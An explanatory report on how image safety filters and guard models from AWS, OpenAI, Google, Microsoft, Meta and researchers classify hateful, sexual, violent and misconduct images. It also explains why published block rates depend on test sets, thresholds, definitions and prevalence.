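# How AI services classify harmful images and how their block rates are measured

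## How image safety filters work and what a percent-blocked figure counts

Companies that offer AI image generators, or chatbots that accept pictures, run safety filters on inputs and outputs. A filter judges a prompt or an image and can block it. It contains one or more classifiers, which are models that give an item a score, or a yes or no, for each category of harm, such as hate, sexual content, violence or misconduct. Companies often sum up a filter's performance in a single percentage. For example, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says in *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) that its image generator of that name "correctly blocks 98.8% of harmful prompts".

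A block rate is the share of a stated set of items that a filter stopped, so you need to know what is in the set to interpret it. To test Nova Canvas, AWS took a private collection of about 3,000 samples, with prompts that ask for abuse, violence, nudity and the like, and counted how many of the harmful prompts the service stopped. Readers will probably take the resulting figure to mean that about one in eighty of all the harmful images people try to make with Nova Canvas gets through, but it covers only the prompts in that collection. It doesn't show whether those prompts resemble what customers type or how many innocent prompts the same filter stops.

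### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user describes a scene, attaches a photograph to edit and asks for four pictures. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first compares the text with OpenAI's rules, before the image generator receives the request, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a safety document published alongside a model). Another check covers the photograph. OpenAI also analyses the photograph and text together, because a harmless portrait and a short instruction can together produce a malicious edit.

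The image model itself may then refuse the request and return text instead of a picture. If it generates a picture, another filter checks it before the user sees it. AWS describes much the same sequence for Nova Canvas: prompt filters, generation, output filters, and delivery if no filter was triggered. The checks on the written request make up the prompt layer, and the checks on uploaded or generated images make up the image layer.

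Some checks happen after the service has delivered its output. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts where it finds a continuing pattern. Microsoft gives businesses that build on its Azure OpenAI service a dashboard with an abuse score between 0 and 1 for each of their users, so that they can slow down or suspend the worst offenders. The requests that a suspension prevents are never made, so a percent-blocked figure can't count them.

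Testers can count prompt blocks, output blocks and model refusals separately because the service reports them differently. Google Cloud returns one field when a filter rejects the prompt and a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY when a filter rejects the output. When the model itself refuses, the code is STOP, the same as for an ordinary finished answer, so a script that counts only filter codes will miss every refusal. Category codes also differ between prompts and images. Violence has a different number for each, while "dangerous content" has a number for prompts only.

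AWS's *Error handling* lists separate messages for blocked text, blocked uploads and blocked outputs. It also distinguishes requests in which the filter blocked all the generated images from those in which it blocked only some. If the filter blocks one of four images, the block rate is 25% when counted by image. When counted by request, it is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether a partial block counts as a block.

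A single test can produce very different block rates, depending on what is counted. In a hypothetical example, a tester sends 1,000 adversarial prompts, which are requests written to produce an image that breaks the rules. The prompt filter stops 500, and the model refuses another 200. Of the 300 images the model generates, 200 are harmless because it softened the scene or misunderstood the request, and 100 break the rules. The output filter stops 80 of those 100 and none of the harmless ones, so the user sees 20 forbidden images. The company could truthfully report that its prompt filter blocks 50% of harmful requests, that its two filters together block 58%, that its output filter catches 80% of harmful images, or that 98% of attempts end safely.

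The order of the stages also complicates measurement. Once a filter blocks a prompt, no image is generated, so nobody can check whether the image would have been harmful. Testers can avoid this by running the generator anyway and checking afterwards which filter would have blocked the request, as OpenAI did for its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Otherwise, the output filter receives only what the earlier stages let through, which is probably harder to classify than the full set of requests, so the filter's block rate will look worse.

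### Uploaded images and generated images

A filter on a chatbot that accepts pictures classifies the photographs, screenshots and drawings that users upload. A filter on an image generator classifies the pictures the service makes. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), by Google's ShieldGemma Team, presents a guard model (a language or vision-language model trained as a safety classifier) for both jobs, and treats "natural" and "synthetic" images as separate challenges. Users also upload synthetic images, so a chatbot's filter has to handle both kinds.

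To test an upload filter, testers label a set of pictures and count how many of the harmful ones the filter blocks. The chatbot behind the filter doesn't affect the result. A test of an image generator usually starts from prompts, so the result depends on the generator as much as on the filter. A model that draws weapons badly, or that tends to turn a violent request into a mild scene, produces fewer harmful images for its filter to catch.

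Context also matters more for uploaded images. A user might attach a news photograph of a bombing and ask for either a caption or a joke about the victims. ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time and does not process conversations that mix text and images. Its developers also exclude harm that arises only from combining an image with the words printed on it.

Some products filter both the images users upload and the images models generate. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes checks on text prompts, uploaded images and generated images for the image generator Imagen. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* describes a filter that checks images in both directions on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for offering models to businesses. Customers can set a different strictness for each direction, but they must turn on image checking because the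 default covers only text. If an image contains writing, the filter reads only the first 100 words. A block rate for such a product could describe uploads, outputs or a mixture, under whatever settings the tester chose.

### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers give an image a score, and the service blocks the image if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, includes an example result for a frame from a war film. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier scores the frame 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags it only for violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat these scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. A children's app could therefore block the frame while a film archive using the same classifier shows it.

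A score of zero can also mean that no check took place. The OpenAI classifier checks only text for hate, so it returns 0 for hate on every image without text, and no threshold can separate the hateful images from the rest.

Changing a filter's threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page, gives the example of a spam classifier that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 catches both, while a threshold of 0.95 catches only the first. The higher threshold avoids a false alarm if the second email is an invoice, but misses spam if the email is spam. The same applies to images. Some harmless pictures, such as a surgeon's photograph of a wound, score higher than some harmful ones, such as a dim picture of a real assault. As long as the scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. SCL's *Ofcom’s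 Proactive Technology Measures*, a British legal commentary on the media regulator's plans for automated moderation, says that tuning a moderation tool to catch more target content typically produces more false alarms. It adds that such tools always lack context from outside the platform, which for many offences can determine whether someone is guilty.

The names vendors give their filter thresholds are easy to misread. Bedrock customers choose a filter strength of None, Low, Medium or High, where High blocks the most. In Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, the options for Imagen run from "block_low_and_above" through "block_medium_and_above", the default, to "block_only_high". "High" describes the content here, so "block_only_high" blocks the least. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* gives medium severity as the default threshold for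 violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, so the filter blocks content it rates medium or high. AWS does not let customers adjust Nova Canvas's safety filters or turn them off.

A fixed threshold can block different images after the model that produces the scores is updated. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

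### The measures, computed from one table

The usual measures all come from four counts. In an invented example, one classifier runs at three thresholds on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless images.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 30 | 300 | 700 |
| Middle | 880 | 120 | 50 | 950 |
| High | 600 | 400 | 5 | 995 |

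Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the filter stopped, and most readers assume this is what a company means when it says it blocks 88% of harmful images. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter stopped by mistake. Precision is the share of stopped items that were truly harmful. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines accuracy as the share of all verdicts that were correct, whether the filter stopped the item or let it through. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it drops sharply if either is low. The safe output rate is the share of all test attempts that ended without a harmful image reaching the user, whatever the reason. The calculation here counts each of the 2,000 images as the result of one attempt.

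| Measure | Calculation at the middle threshold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 880 ÷ 1,000 | 97.0% | 88.0% | 60.0% |
| False positive rate | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 880 ÷ (880 + 50) | 76.4% | 94.6% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy | (880 + 950) ÷ 2,000 | 91.5% at middle; 83.5% at low | 91.5% | 79.8% |
| F1 | 2 × 880 ÷ (2 × 880 + 50 + 120) | 85.5% | 91.2% | 74.8% |
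| Safe output rate | (2,000 − 120) ÷ 2,000 | 98.5% | 94.0% | 80.0% |

A company with this classifier could advertise a block rate of 97%, 88% or 60% by changing only one setting. Google's course material notes that precision and recall often move in opposite directions, as they do here, and advises against relying on accuracy when one class far outnumbers the other. The even split in the example also makes precision look higher than it would be in ordinary traffic, where harmful images are much rarer.

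The safe output rate is easy to misread because harmless images raise it. On this test set, the rate would be 50% with the filter off and 100% with a filter that blocked every image. OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode found a recall of 96.1% and a safe output rate of 99.1% in the same run.

Vendors do not always make clear which measure they are quoting. *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), an AWS document on an older product, states that the filters "accurately block 96.7% of toxic content in the dataset with 78.9% recall". AWS defines recall as the rate at which the filters block toxic prompts, so the filters blocked 78.9% of them. The 96.7% is probably accuracy, which AWS defines in the next sentence, although it could also be precision. If it is accuracy, errors of all kinds made up only 3.3% of the dataset. Since the filters missed 21.1% of the toxic items, toxic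 items can have made up at most 3.3 ÷ 21.1, or about 16%, of what AWS calls a toxic dataset.

Microsoft's dashboard uses "block rate" in yet another sense, to mean the percentage of all content in a customer's live traffic that the filter blocks, whether or not it is harmful. For the middle row of the table, that would be 930 ÷ 2,000, or 46.5%. On a service with few harmful requests, the rate would be very low even if the filter were perfect. Microsoft's list of Azure monitoring counters also has separate entries for blocked volume and harmful volume detected. These can differ because a filter with a medium threshold detects low-severity content but lets it pass.

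### What has to stand beside a block rate

A reader can interpret a block rate once four facts accompany it.

1. The set of items. A percentage of adversarial prompts, of labelled photographs and of a week's traffic are different quantities. Even the medium can be easy to mistake: the classifier in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts images, but the performance table covers text only, and the tests used datasets available in September 2024.

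2. Who labelled the items. The grader is the person or model whose verdict counts as the truth when someone scores a filter. For ChatGPT Images 2.0 it was a model, and OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements. Graders with different rules produce different truths. When the ShieldGemma Team relabelled part of UnsafeBench, a public collection of unsafe images, under Google's policies, so few harmful examples remained for violence and dangerous content that the team reported results on the harmless images instead of F1.

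3. The threshold, or the name of the vendor's setting. Without it, a customer can't tell whether the product as delivered would reach the published figure.

4. The false positive rate at that same threshold. On the ShieldGemma Team's own test of about 500 images for violence, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini caught 100% of the violent ones, with a precision of 40.2%. Violent images made up 32% of the set, so about 160 correct catches came with roughly 240 false alarms among 340 harmless images, a false positive rate of about 70%. ShieldGemma 2 caught 90.4%, and the same calculation gives it a false positive rate of about 10%. The harmless images or prompts need describing as well. For Nova Canvas, AWS reports that 98.1% of harmless prompts pass, but it measured this on fragments of one to three words from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs, and on common nouns and short phrases.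 A filter could pass "red bicycle" every time and still stop a request for a first-aid illustration.

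## How classifiers decide whether an image is hateful, sexual, violent or shows misconduct

Whether a filter blocks that first-aid illustration depends on the kind of classifier it uses and how the vendor defines violence. Older classifiers measure how closely an image resembles concepts or examples that their developers chose in advance. Newer ones are often vision-language models, which take an image and a written policy as input, and some of these write out their reasoning before they classify the image.

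### Comparing an image with stored concepts

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Similar pictures get similar embeddings. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also produces embeddings for text, and it is trained to give a photograph of a dog an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". A developer can therefore check a picture against a phrase without collecting example pictures. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites several image filters that use this idea.

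The best-known early example is the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers published its code and weights in 2022. It worked in four steps:

1. CLIP turned the finished picture into an embedding.
2. The checker computed the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 stored embeddings, which stood for forbidden concepts. For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|). It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
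3. Three more stored embeddings described young children. If the picture came close enough to one of them, the checker lowered its thresholds for all 17 forbidden concepts.
4. If the similarity to any forbidden concept was above that concept's threshold, the user got a black image.

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Later that year, Javier Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a large vocabulary through CLIP and matching the results to the embeddings. The concepts were sexual. The checker had no embeddings for blood, weapons or swastikas, so its block rate on a mixed collection of harmful images would mostly have reflected the share that were sexual.

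A developer can also train a small classifier on the embeddings. The simplest version multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training on labelled images sets the weights. This is fast, but adding a category requires new labelled images and retraining. Xu and colleagues note that many traditional classifiers cover only one domain, such as nudity or violence.

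### Giving a guard model a written policy

*ShieldGemma 2* explains how a guard model can turn a policy into a score. The model receives the image, followed by an instruction to act as a policy expert and keep to the exact wording of the policy. It then receives the policy, for instance a ban on explicit or graphic sexual acts, and a question asking whether the image violates it. The answer must begin with "Yes" or "No".

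A language model picks its next word by giving every candidate a probability. ShieldGemma 2 uses the probabilities of the two permitted answers to compute:

score = (exp(LL(Yes) ÷ T) + α) ÷ (exp(LL(Yes) ÷ T) + exp(LL(No) ÷ T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the word's probability, and the developer chooses T and α. With T = 1 and α = 0, the formula reduces to P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)). Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over other words. The score is then 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. Raising T to 2 would lower the score to 0.59, while keeping T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 would lower it to 0.64.

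α matters most when the model gives little probability to either word, which suggests that it was about to answer some other question. At 0.006 for "Yes" and 0.003 for "No", the score without α is still 0.67, but with an α of 0.1 it is about 0.51. Either way, the score measures how strongly the model prefers "Yes" to "No". It doesn't follow that nine in ten images with a score of 0.9 break the rules.

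ShieldGemma 2 learned to classify images by reproducing how another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, applied Google's policies. Google's team used Gemini 2 Flash to label the training images so that it wouldn't need extensive human labelling. For real photographs, the team started with a huge web collection and kept images whose captions had more than a 10% chance of a violation, according to a text classifier, so the training set probably contains few harmful photographs with innocent captions.

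ShieldGemma 2 checks an image against one policy per request, so checking for three kinds of harm takes three requests. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) instead puts nine categories into a single prompt. Each category lists what an image should not contain and what it can contain. The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category that fits best and a short explanation.

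An operator can change LlavaGuard's policy by moving an item from one list to the other, or by declaring a whole category acceptable. An operator might do this for cannabis, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others. To train the model to follow such changes, the researchers took images labeled "unsafe", added a statement that the category was now allowed, and changed the label to "safe". The ordinary vision-language model they started from mostly gave the same verdict when the policy changed, so a service that puts its policy in the prompt still has to test whether the model follows it.

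Training on one fixed policy can make this worse. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes SafeGuard-VL, a guard model whose developers trained it to recognize what unsafe images contain before introducing policies. Under a policy that permits sexual content, the model allows one of the paper's example images and blocks the others.

Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, processes the user's text and image together and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that the model is not meant for classifying images alone and does not support AI-generated images. It is therefore a poor choice for checking the output of an image generator, and its score on photographs without text would reflect a use that Meta advises against.

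NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a newer guard model built on the same Gemma 3 model as ShieldGemma 2. The model takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, a chatbot's reply and a custom policy. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the user attaches a photograph of a place and asks how to steal money from there. The expected output labels the request unsafe, under "Illegal Activity", and the chatbot's refusal safe. Because the model labels requests and replies separately, a test of it can produce two different block rates from the same conversations, one for requests and one for replies.

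### Reasoning before the verdict

Many policies contain exceptions, and a model that answers immediately has to take all of them into account in one step. *SingGuard* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard model that can check a policy rule by rule. The operator supplies the rules at the time of use. In its slow mode, the model works as follows:

1. It gives a provisional verdict of safe or unsafe.
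2. It summarises the image, any text, and how the two relate.
3. It marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and cites evidence from the content.
4. It gives a final answer, naming the rule that the content broke. It can answer "safe" only if no rule was hit.

Content that no active rule covers counts as safe, even if most people would find it harmful.

Long reasoning on every image would be slow, so SingGuard also has a hybrid mode. It divides the probability of the provisional verdict by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe", which is the same ratio as ShieldGemma 2's with T = 1 and α = 0. If the result reaches a threshold, the model stops without checking the rules, even if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise it checks them. The threshold controls how much work the model does, not how harmful an image must be before the filter blocks it.

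The SingGuard team also found that after the model gives a provisional verdict in its first word, its later reasoning may justify that verdict instead of checking it. Late in training, they rewarded correct final answers but excluded the first word from the update, so that the model could learn to revise its verdict. They also trained it on examples in which edited rules reversed the label for the same content. In tests with changing rules, its accuracy was 74%, against 65% for an ordinary vision-language model.

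*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to video and audio. Its model writes out its reasoning, then labels both the user's request and the chatbot's reply. To create the training data, larger models were given each example with its correct labels and wrote step-by-step arguments for those labels. The guard model learned to imitate these arguments, then trained on examples where its own repeated attempts had given different answers. Long-winded reasoning reduced its reward only when both labels were right, so that it could still reason at length about hard cases. Because the larger models were given the correct labels, their arguments may be better suited to justifying a label than to working out which label is right.

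It isn't clear that the reasoning is worth the extra time. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that gives its label immediately was better than a somewhat larger reasoning model at spotting harmful replies, and took about 1/150 of the time. The reasoning model was better overall at spotting harmful requests. The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and found that the reasoning model gave almost none to the image when it produced its verdict. The image could still have affected the verdict if the model had described it earlier and relied on that description, but the verdict would then miss anything the description left out.

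Companies that sell filters as a service usually disclose less about their designs. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says the company built its classifier on GPT-4o. Microsoft mentions only "neural multiclass classification models". AWS's guide to the Bedrock image filter describes the categories and settings but not the model.

### Which categories apply to images

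A vendor may apply only some of its categories to images. The table shows which categories four tools cover for images.

| Tool | Hate | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Misconduct or crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock image filter | Yes, plus insults | Yes | Yes | No separate category | In some regions |
| OpenAI, moderation endpoint | Text only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text only |
| Microsoft, Foundry content filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such category |
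| *ShieldGemma 2* | No default policy | Yes | Yes | Partly, as "dangerous content" | Partly, as "dangerous content" |

AWS checks images for misconduct in Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In other regions, including London, Mumbai and Sydney, the image filter is a preview version that covers only hate, insults, sexual content and violence. AWS's sample code turns on image checking for those four categories but applies the misconduct filter only to text, so a customer who copies it will not have images checked for misconduct in any region.

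OpenAI applies six of its thirteen categories to images: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. The category for sexual content involving minors applies only to text. OpenAI offers a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, but only to organisations it has approved.

ShieldGemma 2 accepts custom policies, so a developer could write one for hate. But Google's team trained it only for sexual content, violence and dangerous content, and its published results don't show how well it would enforce a hate policy.

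### Hate and insults

AWS defines hate as content that attacks or dehumanises people because of an identity such as race, religion or sexual orientation. For images, the definition also includes hate group symbols. A separate category for insults covers mockery, bullying and rude hand gestures.

A classifier can learn to recognise a swastika fairly easily, but the symbol appears in history books as well as in propaganda. Microsoft sorts images into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. It rates neutral historical or journalistic images safe, lists Nazi symbolism under low and the Nazi flag under medium, and reserves high for images that glorify such symbolism. The classifier therefore has to infer the attitude of whoever made the picture. The low level also includes positive sentiments about identity groups, with the "No Hate Speech" movement as an example, so a filter that blocks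 everything from low upwards could block an anti-racism poster.

A picture and its caption can be hateful together even when neither is hateful alone. For example, a photograph of families leaving a mosque could illustrate a travel article, and the caption "Time to call pest control" could advertise a local business, but pairing them compares Muslims to vermin.

OpenAI's endpoint would check only the caption for hate, and would probably find nothing. ShieldGemma 2 has no default hate policy and isn't designed for such combinations. Guard models that process text and image together could catch the example, but they need training on such cases. *SingGuard* built some by starting from a harmful intent and splitting it between an image and a text that each look harmless.

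### Sexual content

OpenAI defines sexual content as content meant to arouse, and excludes sex education and wellness. ShieldGemma 2's default policy focuses on depictions of explicit or graphic sexual acts, although its examples include "erotic nudity". AWS has a broader definition that includes indirect references to body parts, images of "private parts", and drawings and cartoons with sexual themes. It has no written exception for art, medicine or education.

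These definitions give different results for a photograph of the Venus de Milo, a marble statue with bare breasts. The photograph falls outside OpenAI's definition of sexual content, since few people would say that a museum photograph is meant to arouse, and probably outside ShieldGemma 2's. Under AWS's wording, the result depends on whether breasts count as private parts, which AWS doesn't specify. Helff and colleagues allow artistic nudity only if no genitalia are visible, but their examples of genitalia include an exposed breast, so the photograph violates their default policy.

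Microsoft puts "nudity in artwork" at low severity, but "soft nudity in artwork" at medium. It doesn't explain the difference, and human graders who followed its definitions could reasonably disagree about the statue.

Medical pictures pose a related problem, because an image often doesn't show why it was taken. A clinical photograph of a rash and an amateur nude can show the same part of the body in a similar pose. A doctor's question sent with the picture would help tell them apart, but a filter that receives only the image can't use it.

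A single company's definitions can also vary. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's official description of the model, defines the sexual category as responses that contain erotica. The longer definition in Meta's developer documentation also includes depictions of nude adults. Two testers who each used a different definition would label different sets of images as harmful.

### Violence

OpenAI's violence category covers anything that depicts death, violence or physical injury. The definition makes no exception for news, history or fiction, which is consistent with the high score for the war-film frame in OpenAI's example. ShieldGemma 2's policy is narrower and covers "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence". It allows a news photograph of a bombing if the photograph isn't gratuitous, but editors disagree about what counts as gratuitous.

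Microsoft's severity levels take some account of context. Microsoft rates images of surgery, wounds and hunting as safe, and images of death in a historical or funerary setting as low severity. It rates autopsies, crime scenes, and historical or educational images of genocide as medium, and images of a corpse in a war crime as high. A newspaper's photograph of a massacre could therefore get the most severe rating even though it is meant to inform. The levels also overlap, because Microsoft gives the flags of ISIS and al-Qaeda as an example of low severity but lists terrorist flags under high.

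Helff and colleagues have a separate category for disasters. It forbids content about people who have died or suffered harm but permits respectful news coverage, so a respectful news photograph of earthquake victims fits both rules. Such overlaps may help explain why LlavaGuard does worse on images that human annotators considered borderline. The larger version's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe images, was 94% on clear cases and 88% on borderline ones.

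### Misconduct

AWS defines misconduct as prompts and responses that seek or provide information about committing crimes, or about harming, defrauding or exploiting others. This definition fits text better than images. An image falls under it because of the information it gives, so a harmful one might be a circuit diagram, a template for a fake payslip or a photograph of written instructions.

Harmful images can look ordinary. The wiring diagram for a detonator may resemble one for a doorbell, and a classifier that compares embeddings would probably place them close together. To tell them apart, a model has to read the labels and identify what the device does. The Bedrock filter has a 100-word limit, so most of a full page of instructions goes unread. NVIDIA's guard model resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, which could make small print on a scanned page illegible.

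The opposite mistake is also possible, because a picture of a crime may not help anyone commit one. ShieldGemma 2's policy on dangerous content covers images that facilitate or encourage real-world harm, such as instructions for building firearms. When Google's team relabelled part of the UnsafeBench collection, they found that some pictures originally labelled "illegal activity" did not violate this policy.

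Helff and colleagues forbid pictures of people planning or committing crimes, but allow explanations of how crimes happen if they aren't detailed enough to serve as a guide. A photograph of someone shoplifting would break their policy, but AWS would probably allow it because it teaches the viewer little about how to shoplift.

The criminal intent may also be only in the user's question, as in NVIDIA's example of the photograph and the request for help with stealing. A correct image classifier would pass the photograph, so counting it as a missed harmful image would make the classifier look worse than it is.

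### One photograph under two definitions

AWS's written definition of violence includes imagery of weapons "with the intent to harm". A photograph of a pistol in a glass display case, with nobody in the picture, shows no sign of such intent, so it should pass. But AWS's sample code for image generators includes a comment that the prompt "A gun" should be blocked for violence. If the classifier does block that prompt, it may be stricter than the definition and may block the photograph too.

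Microsoft lists guns "in display and in use" under low severity. It classifies hunting, shooting sports and toy guns as safe, but doesn't exempt a real pistol on display. Whether a photograph of that pistol is blocked depends on the threshold. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* gives low as the default for image models and medium for text models. An image model with the low default would therefore block the photograph, but a service that used the medium default would allow it.

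The difference can change a published percentage. Suppose a test set contains 80 pictures of people being attacked and 20 of weapons on display, and a filter blocks all the attack pictures but none of the weapon pictures. If the grader uses AWS's written definition, only the 80 attack pictures are harmful, and the filter's recall is 100%. If the grader counts everything that Microsoft rates low or above, all 100 are harmful, and the recall is 80%. A second filter that blocks all 100 would have perfect recall under both definitions, but 20 false alarms under AWS's.

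Google found a similar effect in its tests for *ShieldGemma 2*. It ran LlavaGuard on the same images twice, once with LlavaGuard's original policy and instructions and once with Google's, and scored both runs against labels that followed Google's policy. For sexual content, LlavaGuard's precision was 48% with its own policy and 67% with Google's. Meta published no comparison between Llama Guard 4 and competitors' models because those models typically follow different policies, which would make direct comparisons impossible.

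## What the arithmetic says about carrying a test result over to real traffic

Even if a vendor and its customer agree on every definition and nobody changes the threshold, the filter's precision can be far lower on live traffic than in the test, because harmful images are much rarer in live traffic. Its recall can also change if the harmful images that users send differ from those in the test set.

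### Precision depends on how rare harmful images are

Prevalence is the share of all images that are truly harmful. In a collection of N images, N × prevalence are harmful, and the filter stops a share of them equal to its recall. The other N × (1 − prevalence) are harmless, and it stops a share of those equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the correct blocks by all the blocks gives precision, and N cancels out:

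precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

*Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem for medical screening. Doctors call recall "sensitivity", precision "positive predictive value", and 1 minus the false positive rate "specificity".

Suppose a filter has a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 2%. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.01), or about 98%. On a million images from a service where 0.1% are harmful, the same filter with the same error rates blocks 880 of the 1,000 harmful images, but also 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 19,980. Its precision is then 880 ÷ 20,860, or about 4%, so about 23 in every 24 images it blocks are harmless.

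| Measure | 50% harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 83.0% | 30.8% | 4.2% |
| F1 | 92.6% | 85.4% | 45.6% | 8.1% |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Safe output rate | 94.0% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Share of all images blocked | 45.0% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

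Accuracy and the safe output rate improve even as precision falls sharply. In the last column, a filter that blocked nothing would have an accuracy of 99.9%, which is better than this filter's. This filter could raise only one false alarm per 1,135 harmless images, a rate of about 0.09%, if half of its blocks were to be correct at that prevalence.

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several guard models on 3,000 random user prompts sent to Polish-language chatbots. The prompts were text, but the same arithmetic applies to images. The team's own small model flagged 85 prompts, and human annotators agreed with 66 of those verdicts, a precision of 78%. Llama Guard 3 8B, an older text model from Meta, flagged 323, of which 44 (14%) were harmful under its own categories. The annotators read only prompts that at least one model had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful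 prompts all the models missed.

Good precision on live traffic doesn't imply good recall either. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 83.7% of a sample of posts labelled by the social network's moderation service were harmful. In a random sample of posts, however, the service had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful ones.

A useless filter can also score well on a lopsided test set. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested their Polish text classifier on a public collection in which 97% of the prompts concern crime. They point out that a classifier that always answered "crime" would score an F1 of 0.910, pooled across all categories, on their test portion. When they chose thresholds using this collection, which contains almost no safe text, their classifier flagged every safe input as crime.

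### When recall and the false positive rate carry over

Recall is calculated from harmful images alone, so prevalence doesn't affect it. If a service receives ten times as many harmful images of exactly the same kinds, the filter will stop the same share of them. The false positive rate likewise depends only on the harmless images.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states the condition formally. Let x be the image and y its true label, harmful or harmless. Under label shift, also called prior shift, the share of each label p(y) changes but p(x | y), the distribution of images within each label, stays the same. The paper proves that a fixed classifier's recall and false positive rate then also stay the same. The classifier's verdict depends only on the image, so if the images within each label come from the same distribution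 as before, the same share of them will get a "harmful" verdict. The paper's example is a pneumonia outbreak, in which many more patients are ill but the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y | x), the chance that a given input has a given label, stays the same. Here, users send different images from those in the test, but the grader would still label any particular image the same way. Recall can then rise or fall, depending on whether the new images are easier or harder for the filter to classify.

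If the labels themselves change, Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it concept shift. This might happen when a hate group adopts a harmless cartoon character as its symbol, or when a company rewrites its policy.

Researchers have disagreed about how often a classifier's error rates hold when the class shares change. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against assuming that they will, partly because a class may contain subclasses that grow at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the warning was overstated. They argued that the rates should hold where the class causes the features, as an infection causes its symptoms. But they accepted the point about subclasses and gave the example of mobile phone fraud. If one kind of fraudster multiplies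 faster than the others, the share of fraud that a detector catches may change.

Harmful images include nudity, beheadings, swastikas and fake payslips, which have little in common except that a policy forbids them. There is no reason to expect them all to become more common at the same rate.

### The mix of categories

A filter's overall recall is the average of its recall in each category, weighted by that category's share of the harmful images. The next table applies three mixes of categories to one hypothetical filter.

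| Category | Recall | Equal mix | Mostly sexual | Mostly misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 95% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| Violence | 85% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Hate | 80% | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Misconduct | 60% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall recall** | | **80%** | **89%** | **72.5%** |

For the second mix, the calculation is 0.70 × 95 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.10 × 60 = 89.25. A tester could get 88% from the same filter by making 65% of the harmful images sexual and dividing the rest equally. The tester might do this only because sexual images are the easiest to collect, but the 88% figure would badly mislead a customer whose users mostly try to forge documents.

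If a vendor publishes recall for each category, customers can calculate overall recall for their own mix of categories. Customers who don't know their mix can still tell that overall recall lies between the lowest and highest category figures, here 60% and 95%, as long as the images within each category resemble those in the test.

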